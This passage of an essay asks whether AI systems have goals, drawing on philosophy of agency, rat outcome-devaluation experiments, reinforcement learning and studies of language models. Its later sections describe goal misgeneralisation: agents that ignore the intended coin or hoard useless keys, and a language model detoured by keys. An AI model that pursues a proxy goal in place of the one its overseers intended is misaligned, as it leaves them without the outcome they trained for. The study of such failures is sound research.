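Davidson would have denied that any of the four wants anything. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he conceded that someone might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's movements than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. He thought this showed that such explanations can be useful even when false.

Davidson argued that wanting something requires beliefs, since a missile that wanted to hit an aeroplane would need some idea of what an aeroplane is. He also argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. If you think there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you are surprised because you realise that what you believed was false. He thought that creatures can grasp this difference between what they believe and what is true only by communicating with one another about a world they share, though he admitted that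 he did not know how to prove this. He concluded that only creatures with a language can have beliefs or desires.

The usual objection to Davidson is that dogs and babies plainly want things. A dog that has chased a cat to the wrong tree will look somewhere else without thinking that it had a false belief. Davidson could reply that a missile changes course too, so changing course is not the same as recognising a mistake. That reply is fair, but it supports a conclusion about belief more than one about goals. Even if a one-year-old lacks the concept of belief, she reaches round a cushion to get a toy, and we need some word for what organises her reaching. Davidson's conditions suit the kind of intention that a person can state and defend, and "goal" is a reasonable word for something less. Fluent text alone would not have satisfied him either, because he thought that what speakers mean depends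 partly on their dealings with the things they talk about.

### A profile of agency

Dung avoids choosing a single condition by giving each system a profile on five dimensions. Two of them, goal-directedness and intentionality, cover ground that Dennett, Butlin and Davidson dispute. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without prompting and, at a higher level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, and planning starts with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Applied to two of Ruth's controllers, his criteria give roughly these results:

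| Dimension | Trained network | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | basic: keeps the air clear, but from learned values of actions | high: calculates the value of outcomes |
| Autonomy | moderate: runs unprompted and has learned, but towards a reward someone else chose | the same |
| Efficacy | high within one kitchen | the same |
| Planning | minimal | greater, up to the number of steps it looks ahead |
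| Intentionality | none | perhaps something like beliefs, but no reflection on reasons |

Under Dung's rule for comparing profiles, the planner has more agency than the network because the planner matches or beats the network on every dimension. A language model that only answers prompts has less autonomy and efficacy in one respect than Ruth's thermostat, which works without prompting and moves a real window. If the model can plan and the thermostat can't, neither has more agency overall.

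Efficacy is the dimension most open to challenge. If Ruth unplugs the motor, the planner loses its efficacy even though its calculations haven't changed. Dung accepts a similar consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. On his account, they are still agents and score highly on the other dimensions, but they have less efficacy. Keeping the dimensions separate makes this easier to accept, because losing the use of one's arms is then not evidence of having fewer goals.

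### What could a language model want?

Language models complicate these accounts because, unlike Ruth's controllers, they can say what they are trying to do. Frankish applies Dennett's theory, the most permissive one, to see how much it lets us attribute to them. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, such as where he married, whether he was in Rome on his wedding day, where his bride was that day, and which town an admirer should visit to see where the wedding took place. Every answer fitted the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and the answers would have been hard to predict without attributing that belief to ChatGPT. In another trial, however, it answered Paris.

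People speak to inform, warn or comfort one another, and Frankish traces these desires to the needs of living, social creatures. A language model has no needs, so he attributes only one basic desire to it, which is to play what he calls the chat game by making replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. A chess program likewise has only the desire to play chess. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

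Dung suggests instead that a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, has the goal of predicting text accurately. Frankish replies that to predict a chatbot's answers from this goal, we would have to credit the chatbot with very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and would gain almost nothing by doing so. The two suggestions may be compatible, since Frankish is describing a finished chatbot. Butlin denies that a base model has any goal, because its outputs never affect its later inputs during training, so it can't learn to choose a word for the sake of what that word makes possible later. This argument would not apply to a model that developers also trained by reinforcement on tasks with many steps.

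Frankish's appeal to needs fits badly with the theory he is using, because if successful prediction is what matters, a system can have goals without having needs. His better argument is that we attribute many desires to people because their speech connects with everything else they do, whereas a chatbot only produces text. This was reasonable for the chatbot he tested, but Goldstein and Levinstein discuss language models that now work as coding agents in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Given a task, such a system divides it into parts, edits files, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. "It wants the tests to pass" predicts this behaviour much better than "it wants to play the chat game".

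Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave the question open. They note that the user sets a coding agent's goals, and that each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, since people also take on goals at someone else's request, and can have a goal for only an afternoon.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce quite different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single goal that the system pursues by various means. They describe experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model made higher offers if it had already played the responder. They see signs of strategic ability in such results, but the results could equally be signs of how easily a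 recent exchange changes the model's behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent playing chess doesn't share the goals of the one writing poetry. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its words don't always match its beliefs. The first reply fits the coding cases well, as long as behaviour is stable within a session. The second is riskier, because someone who can always say that the model was lying can fit almost any behaviour to almost any goal. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt, which followers of Dennett would consider the right kind of evidence.

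Philosophers who, like Dretske, think goals require internal representations need evidence from inside the system. Researchers have found states inside language models that look a little like intentions, including features for a rhyming word that become active before the model writes the line leading up to it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the search for internal representations to make faster progress, because we can examine everything inside a language model. But they add that a representation may not count as a belief or desire if it doesn't guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next.

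### What depends on the answer

Which condition matters depends on why we are asking. If Ruth only wants to predict what the window will do on an ordinary morning, Dennett's test is enough, but if the neighbour may light a bonfire, she also needs to know whether she has bought the network or the planner. Neither system can be responsible for what it does, because neither can consider whether to give up its goal for a better reason. When a controller does damage, we should therefore hold whoever chose its reward responsible, much as the hypnotist is held responsible in law. Moral standing is harder to settle. According to Dung, the dominant view is that a being matters morally for its own sake if it can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but several philosophers think some form of agency may be enough. He argues that a system without even basic goal-directedness can have no interests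 based on agency, but that a goal-directed system may not be affected in any way that matters to it when its goals are frustrated. Ruth may therefore do the planner no wrong by unplugging it while the kitchen is still full of smoke.

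## How is a goal tested in an animal that cannot give reasons?

A rat that presses a lever for food can't say why. It may press because it wants the food, which psychologists call goal-directed behavior. Or the sight of the lever may have come to trigger the movement whether or not the rat still wants the food, which they call a habit. The pressing can look the same in both cases, so experimenters have to change something else and see whether the pressing changes too.

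### A belief and a desire

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson restate a standard they proposed in 1990. We should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action results from a belief about its outcome and a desire for that outcome. So the behaviour should change if the action stops producing the outcome, and also if the outcome loses its value for the animal. Ruth, who opens a window to let smoke out, meets both criteria. She wouldn't open it if a bonfire outside meant that this would only let more smoke in, or if she were trying to smoke a ham.

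Psychologists test the link between action and outcome by breaking it. They may deliver food just as often when the animal does nothing, or withhold it whenever the animal responds. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed the second kind of test. It had begun pecking at a small visual signal that always came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away, food began to follow the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

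Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that an animal in such an experiment may still believe its response works, since it sometimes gets food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon got food only when it did not peck, and that getting food made it start pecking again. An attraction to whatever signals food can explain why it resumed, but a belief that pecking produces food can't.

### Making the food worthless

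The standard test of the desire is outcome devaluation. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe how Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson carried it out in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever the rats did.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one.
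3. The experimenters put the lever back and counted the presses, but delivered no pellets.

Rats that had lost their taste for the pellet they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had lost their taste for the free pellet. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a familiar food, so neither the illness nor the loss of taste alone explains the difference. But the rats did not stop pressing altogether, and the remaining presses may have been habitual.

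The lack of food in the last step is essential. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed the lever, tasted something disgusting and pressed less from then on, without knowing beforehand what the lever was for. But the rat had never got a pellet it disliked by pressing the lever, so it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting.

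A rat that keeps pressing the lever has not necessarily formed a habit, because the experimenter may have failed to change what it wants. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard it works for sugar water only if it has previously had the chance to drink sugar water while thirsty.

Experiments differ on whether rats must taste a devalued food again before they work less for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking sucrose. They later pressed a lever less for sucrose only if they had tasted it again in the meantime and found that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When one food was devalued, they did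 less of the action that had earned it, even though they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, one with a lever and one with a chain, to get sucrose. Half the rats fell ill immediately afterwards and half six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In the test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. So a rat can seem goal-directed in one step of a sequence and habitual in the step before only because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the outcome.

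### What turns an action into a habit

The amount of training alone is a poor guide to whether an animal's action is goal-directed. Psychologists long thought that practice makes actions less goal-directed. In the textbook pattern, rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats that saw the lever slide into the box at the start of each trial were sensitive to devaluation after one session but rapidly became insensitive with more training. Yet *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports rats that still pressed less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 sessions. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) even found that goal-directed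 control appeared to grow with practice.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits develop when the animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it does and how much it gets. This depends partly on the schedule of rewards. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. If the chance is one in ten, 10 presses a minute earn one pellet on average and 20 presses earn two. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, like nectar refilling a flower. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for the rate of reward,

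Y = B / (tB + a),

where B is the rate of pressing, t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. With t and a both set to 1, 10 presses a minute earn 0.91 pellets and 20 presses earn 0.95. The extra effort is almost wasted, so the rat has little chance to learn that pressing matters.

Rats behave as this explanation predicts. In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues matched the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to be rewarded on either, and devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

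Inducing habits in people has proved much harder. Until 2018, only a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues, with 31 people, had shown that extra practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five more attempts to show this effect. In the first, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and delivered no shocks to either. Responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent, against 2 per cent for the other, and extra practice made no significant difference. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's, in which people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they wanted no more.

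| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | Bayes factor against an effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses | 8,642 presses | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses | 11,407 presses | 3.71 |

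A Bayes factor of 4 means that the results were four times as likely if practice made no difference to sensitivity as if it did. The last three experiments are therefore moderate evidence against an effect, and the first two are close to uninformative. De Wit and colleagues admit that longer training might have worked, and cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form. A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did produce habits with longer training, using a phone app outside the laboratory. Testing for habits by breaking the link between action and reward seems to work no better. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test also failed, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

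De Wit and colleagues also point out a weakness in the test. If someone keeps working for a worthless outcome, her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she has a strong habit or is bad at working out what her actions lead to.

### Stored values and a model

Reinforcement-learning researchers distinguish habit from goal-directed action by what an agent stores. A model-free agent stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards. A model-based agent stores what each action leads to, and uses that to work out each action's value when it has to choose. Ruth's trained network was model-free, and her planner was model-based.

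Suppose each agent has learned to press a lever for sugar and pull a chain for grain, and the lever is worth 1.0 and the chain 0.6. The sugar then becomes worthless while the lever and chain are out of reach. The model-free agent still has 1.0 stored for the lever, so it presses the lever. The model-based agent calculates that the lever leads to sugar, now worth 0, and the chain leads to grain, still worth 0.6, so it pulls the chain.

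The same figures show why the experimenter delivers no food. Suppose that the model-free agent removes half the error in its stored value after each press. If a press delivered the worthless sugar, the lever's value would fall to

1.0 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.5,

and the agent would pull the chain next time, just as the model-based agent does. Getting no food also lowers the lever's value to 0.5. But the value falls equally for a model-free agent whose sugar is still good, so a difference between these two agents could not come from anything they learned during the test.

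An agent can pass a devaluation test without looking ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses agents that store which outcomes tend to follow each action and multiply these by the outcomes' current values. If such an agent has stored that pressing a lever leads to sugar, it stops pressing as soon as sugar is worth nothing. To distinguish it from an agent with a full model, an experimenter has to change a later step. Suppose the lever opens a hatch with sugar behind it, and the agent finds the hatch empty on a day when the lever is absent. An agent with a full model can infer that the lever is now useless, but the stored record for the lever still includes sugar.

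It is also doubtful that human habits are model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome was devalued, while model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone-app study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes a rival view that repeating an action strengthens the habit whether or not the action was rewarding.

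### Testing a network that has stopped learning

Adams and Dickinson's procedure relies on the illness leaving a trace in the rat. A trained network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are usually frozen. If the network also keeps no memory of what happened between two identical inputs, it will give the same output to both. An experimenter who made the sugar worthless without changing the input would therefore learn nothing from seeing the network continue to press.

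The new value therefore has to appear in the input, as it already does in experiments with people. In de Wit and colleagues' coin task, participants heard that there had been a stock market crash and saw crosses over the coins that were now worthless. For a network, two extra inputs could give the current values of sugar and grain. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) applies this principle to an agent whose goal-directed part receives the goal as an additional input, while its habitual part does not.

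Training has to make those inputs useful for getting rewards. If sugar was always worth more than grain during training, the network could get every reward by pressing the lever without using the numbers. It would then fail the test for much the same reason as the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. But if training included every combination of values, the network might have learned a separate response to each. The fairest test uses values that varied during training, in combinations the network has not met.

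A network with a memory can also get the information from experience. Psychologists often study this with the two-step task. A first choice between A and B leads to one of two places, X or Y, where there may be a reward. A usually leads to X and B usually leads to Y. In the version in *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological experiments for language models, this happens 70 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in Y by chance and finds a reward there. A model-free agent tends to choose A again, because that choice led to a reward. A model-based agent tends to switch to B, because B leads to Y 70 per cent of the time and A only 30 per cent. People's choices show a mix of the two patterns.

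Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then works as a fast learning system of its own. To model this, they used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on a series of related tasks. The network then adapted to new tasks with its weights fixed, and in the two-step task it behaved as though it were model-based. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later evidence of a similar division in the brain, where learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections between neurons and learning within a session relied on the neurons' ongoing activity.

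The result means that knowing how a network was trained isn't enough to infer how it chooses. It doesn't show that the network contains a model of the task. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier report of the work, Wang and colleagues call the behaviour model-based only "if interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience". A network could make the same choices by following a rule such as "after a reward in Y, choose B", which is a habit triggered by recent events.

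### Language models and outcomes they prefer

More recent studies have applied parts of this approach to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models value situations for what they lead to. It used 20 imaginary processes, each with two starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might have a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other a 20 per cent chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a consistent agent should value the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2. The preferences of more capable models fitted this pattern better. But these were stated preferences, and the experiment did not test whether the models would act to reach the better ending.

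In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and used the choices to work out each model's ranking. The rankings predicted an average of 94 per cent of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

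Work for a highly ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could have done better, because telling them how important it was to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, so they were not simply ignoring it.

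These results are good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't predict how hard it will work for them. They are weaker evidence that the model has no preferences, because someone can have preferences and still work equally hard, as a conscientious translator does whichever charity her client supports. The study also compared outcomes of different value rather than lowering the value of one that a model was already working for. A true devaluation test could let a model collect two kinds of token for points, tell it that one kind had become worthless, and record what it collected next without showing it the score. Telling the model explicitly would probably make the test too easy. Requiring it to infer the loss of value from something it had read earlier would be closer to the rats' problem.

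If a model failed, we would still need to know whether it had acted from habit or planned badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical way to tell these apart by estimating a model's preferences together with its tendency to repeat earlier actions and its failures to consider later consequences. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes changing the value without mentioning it in the text. Experimenters would reward or punish a model in a maze by directly altering its internal activity after each move, and later reverse the rewards. This resembles the rats' illness more closely than an announcement does, but it is still only a proposal.

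### Flexibility or desire?

A sceptic can object that passing these tests shows flexibility, not desire. Ruth's planner would pass both, since it responds to the bonfire and to any change in the number attached to clear air, yet it seems odd to conclude that it wants clear air. The rat, by contrast, refuses the spoiled pellet when it doesn't have to work for it, so the rat's own tastes have changed, whereas someone else typed in the planner's number.

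Heyes and Dickinson would reply that attributing goals without such tests is worse. People readily attribute purposes to anything that behaves suitably, even sunflowers that turn towards the light. Evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings so well that behaviour involving no belief or desire will look rational in ordinary conditions. We can discover that an explanation by belief and desire is wrong only in unusual conditions, where the normal response no longer benefits the animal. This is a strong argument for treating the tests as a minimum, but it does not show that whatever passes them has desires in the full sense.

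Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, defends a position between these two. She argues that an animal can have reasons for acting that are tied to a particular context, even if it can't use what it knows in other contexts or has no general concepts. The reasons are the animal's own only if it can make mistakes. The rat may be making one when it works for sucrose because it has not yet discovered that it now dislikes sucrose. It is harder to say what would count as a mistake by the planner about the value of clear air, since Ruth sets that value.

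So passing the test is good evidence that a system has a goal, in the sense of an outcome that organises its behaviour, but poor evidence that the outcome matters to the system. Failing the test doesn't show that the behaviour never had a purpose. For example, someone who sets off for the office by mistake on a Saturday is following a habit she formed by going to work.

The test also requires the experimenter to guess correctly which outcome the action is meant to achieve. If Clare steals for relief, making the socks worthless to her would not change her stealing.

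## Which goal does a learned policy have when several fit its behaviour?

A policy's behaviour in training usually fits several guesses about which outcome it pursues. Suppose the network that opens Ruth's kitchen window was trained on days when the kitchen was either both hot and smoky or neither. Clearing smoke and cooling the room would have earned the same reward. The difference would show only on a hot day without smoke, or when a guest lit a cigarette in a cold kitchen.

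Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even if the designer specified the goal perfectly.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies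 and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the goal the researchers intended. They suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent signs of progress.

"Getting to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits better. But the network also had a critic, a part that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be a mistake to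 look for a single goal for the whole network.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is an error only if the researchers meant it to look for lines, and nothing in the training indicated that. A person with the same training might well have chosen the gem too.

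More varied training helps. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went to it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it came to, and each chest it opened used up one key. It earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

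The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although the detour only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already carried, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That goal had worked well in training, when keys were scarce and chests were plentiful.

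This looks rather like kleptomania. The agent skilfully gathers things it has no use for, just as Clare took socks she didn't need.

But Clare's socks are useless by her own standards, whereas the surplus keys are useless for the researchers' goal of opening chests. If the agent's goal is to collect keys, it is behaving sensibly. We could call its behaviour compulsive only if we already knew that it wanted the chests open, which is the point in dispute. The agent also shows no sign of the mounting tension and relief that psychiatrists look for. Its history is different too, because each key was worth collecting in training. A closer human parallel may be someone who lived through a shortage and still fills her cupboards with tins, although, unlike the agent, she doesn't try to get the ones she already has.

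### The same failure since 2025

Researchers now try to predict and prevent this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual aim of training, which is to maximise average reward, with minimising the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies at the end of 999 levels out of 1,000 and elsewhere in one. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the stray coin averages 9.99 points instead of 10, so training on average reward has almost nothing to correct. But its regret on the odd level is the full 10 points, so training that minimises the largest regret will concentrate on that level.

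The paper proves that a wrong goal can survive when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, although they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest regret. If the coin is at the end of every available level, running to the end has no regret, so minimising regret can't help either.

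*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether we can predict what an agent will pursue from how it was trained. It reports tests of agents from over 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It focuses on agents trained in several successive stages, about which researchers knew comparatively little.

Language models can be drawn to useless keys as well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate a text maze to a goal square. The prompt explained what keys and doors were. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless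 key on 67 per cent of runs. Yet it reached the goal on 98.9 per cent of runs in the maze without a door, so the key distracted it there but did not replace its goal. The model may have carried over an expectation that keys matter, as they usually do in puzzles.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what reward an agent is maximising from what it does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and found that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment leaves infinitely many answers. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R, one for each state of the environment, if and only if

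(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains those under action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy, with γ discounting later rewards. So the condition requires that no single action would lead, on average, to better states than the action the agent takes.

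If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the agent does, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, also doesn't change whether the condition holds. Amin and Singh reasonably regard these changes as harmless, like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars.

An experimenter can reduce the remaining ambiguity, which is the one that matters in CoinRun, by changing the environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of the routes. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent chooses y over x if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. She now knows that it values both squares, and roughly how their values compare.

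An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could recall all the rewards, up to the choice of units. She would first find the agent's favourite state by making it choose between pairs of states, then between the winners, until one was left. She would find its least favourite in the same way. For every other state, she would offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty about every state at once, so with 100 states she would need about 21 experiments to get each value to within 0.01.

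That is very few, but the method assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same rewards in every environment, however strange. A frozen network trained only on ordinary mazes can't be relied on to do that. Arghal and colleagues think the assumptions are also unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

### When the agent may plan badly

If an agent may also be irrational, its behaviour depends on both its reward and its planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The key collector might

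- value keys and plan well;
- value open chests but have a bias towards hoarding keys;
- value nothing and simply have a planner that produces these movements;
- hate keys and always choose the worst action by its own standards.

Testing the agent in more mazes doesn't help, because each explanation can include a planner that produces the right movements in every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. An explanation that adds only that the agent values nothing is about as short as a complete explanation can be, while a sensible account of a person's values and biases has to describe both. Adding little more than two minus signs reverses any explanation, so that the agent hates what it seemed to love and plans to bring about what it hates. The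 argument is partly informal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to assume something about the agent's rationality or its values that we can't learn from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. We don't seriously consider that Clare hates socks and always does what she most wants to avoid, although we do wonder whether she wants to steal or merely fails to stop herself. We have less reason to assume that a trained network's biases resemble ours. But we usually know what it was rewarded for and how it was trained, which is evidence the theorem leaves out.

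### When its beliefs are unknown

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable, because its behaviour also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how patients respond in training. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models of how blood pressure affects recovery fit the training data perfectly but disagree about these new patients:

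| Patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned one model and A if it has learned the other, and its behaviour in training doesn't show which one it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. In this case, she can be certain that the system will prefer B only if two proportions of the training patients add up to more than 1: those who had good blood pressure and recovered on B, and those who had good blood pressure and did not recover on A. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2, so she cannot be certain. Neither proportion can be larger than the proportion with good blood pressure, so the two can add up to more than 1 only if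 more than half the training patients already had the good blood pressure that the drug produces. This is a demanding requirement, because the drug is supposed to create a new situation.

Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of models it could have. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, she can't rule out any choice with certainty. The same is true if the system pursues some substitute for recovery and she doesn't know how that substitute relates to recovery. In both cases, she could often still make a good guess.

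The key collector's detours might likewise come from a wrong belief. It could have wanted to open the chests all along and acted as though it would still need every key, as it did in training. In the test maze, this would look the same as wanting the keys.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suggests a direct test for separating such possibilities. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent as the one it took, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. If the smoke were certain to leave the kitchen anyway, Ruth would be just as happy to leave the window shut, so she intended to let the smoke out. Letting in the neighbour's cat was a side effect, because she would still need to open the window even if the cat were certain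 to get in anyway.

In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as under π].

The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y either way. Y must also contain only outcomes that are needed to satisfy the inequality. This definition allows for people with several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and might keep her money if she stood to gain only one of these. She intends all three outcomes, but she doesn't intend to get the newsletter that comes with her donation.

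The full definition also fixes outcomes only in circumstances where the agent's choice affected them. For example, a video app doesn't intentionally keep its user watching on evenings when he has fallen asleep with the app running.

Suppose the key collector is in a maze with four keys and two chests. It collects all the keys, opens both chests and loses 0.6 units of utility by walking. It values either open chests or keys, at 1 unit each.

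| | If it values open chests | If it values keys |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the keys and opens the chests | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 |
| Stays put while someone opens both chests for free | 2 | 0 |
| Stays put while someone hands it all four keys | 0 | 4 |

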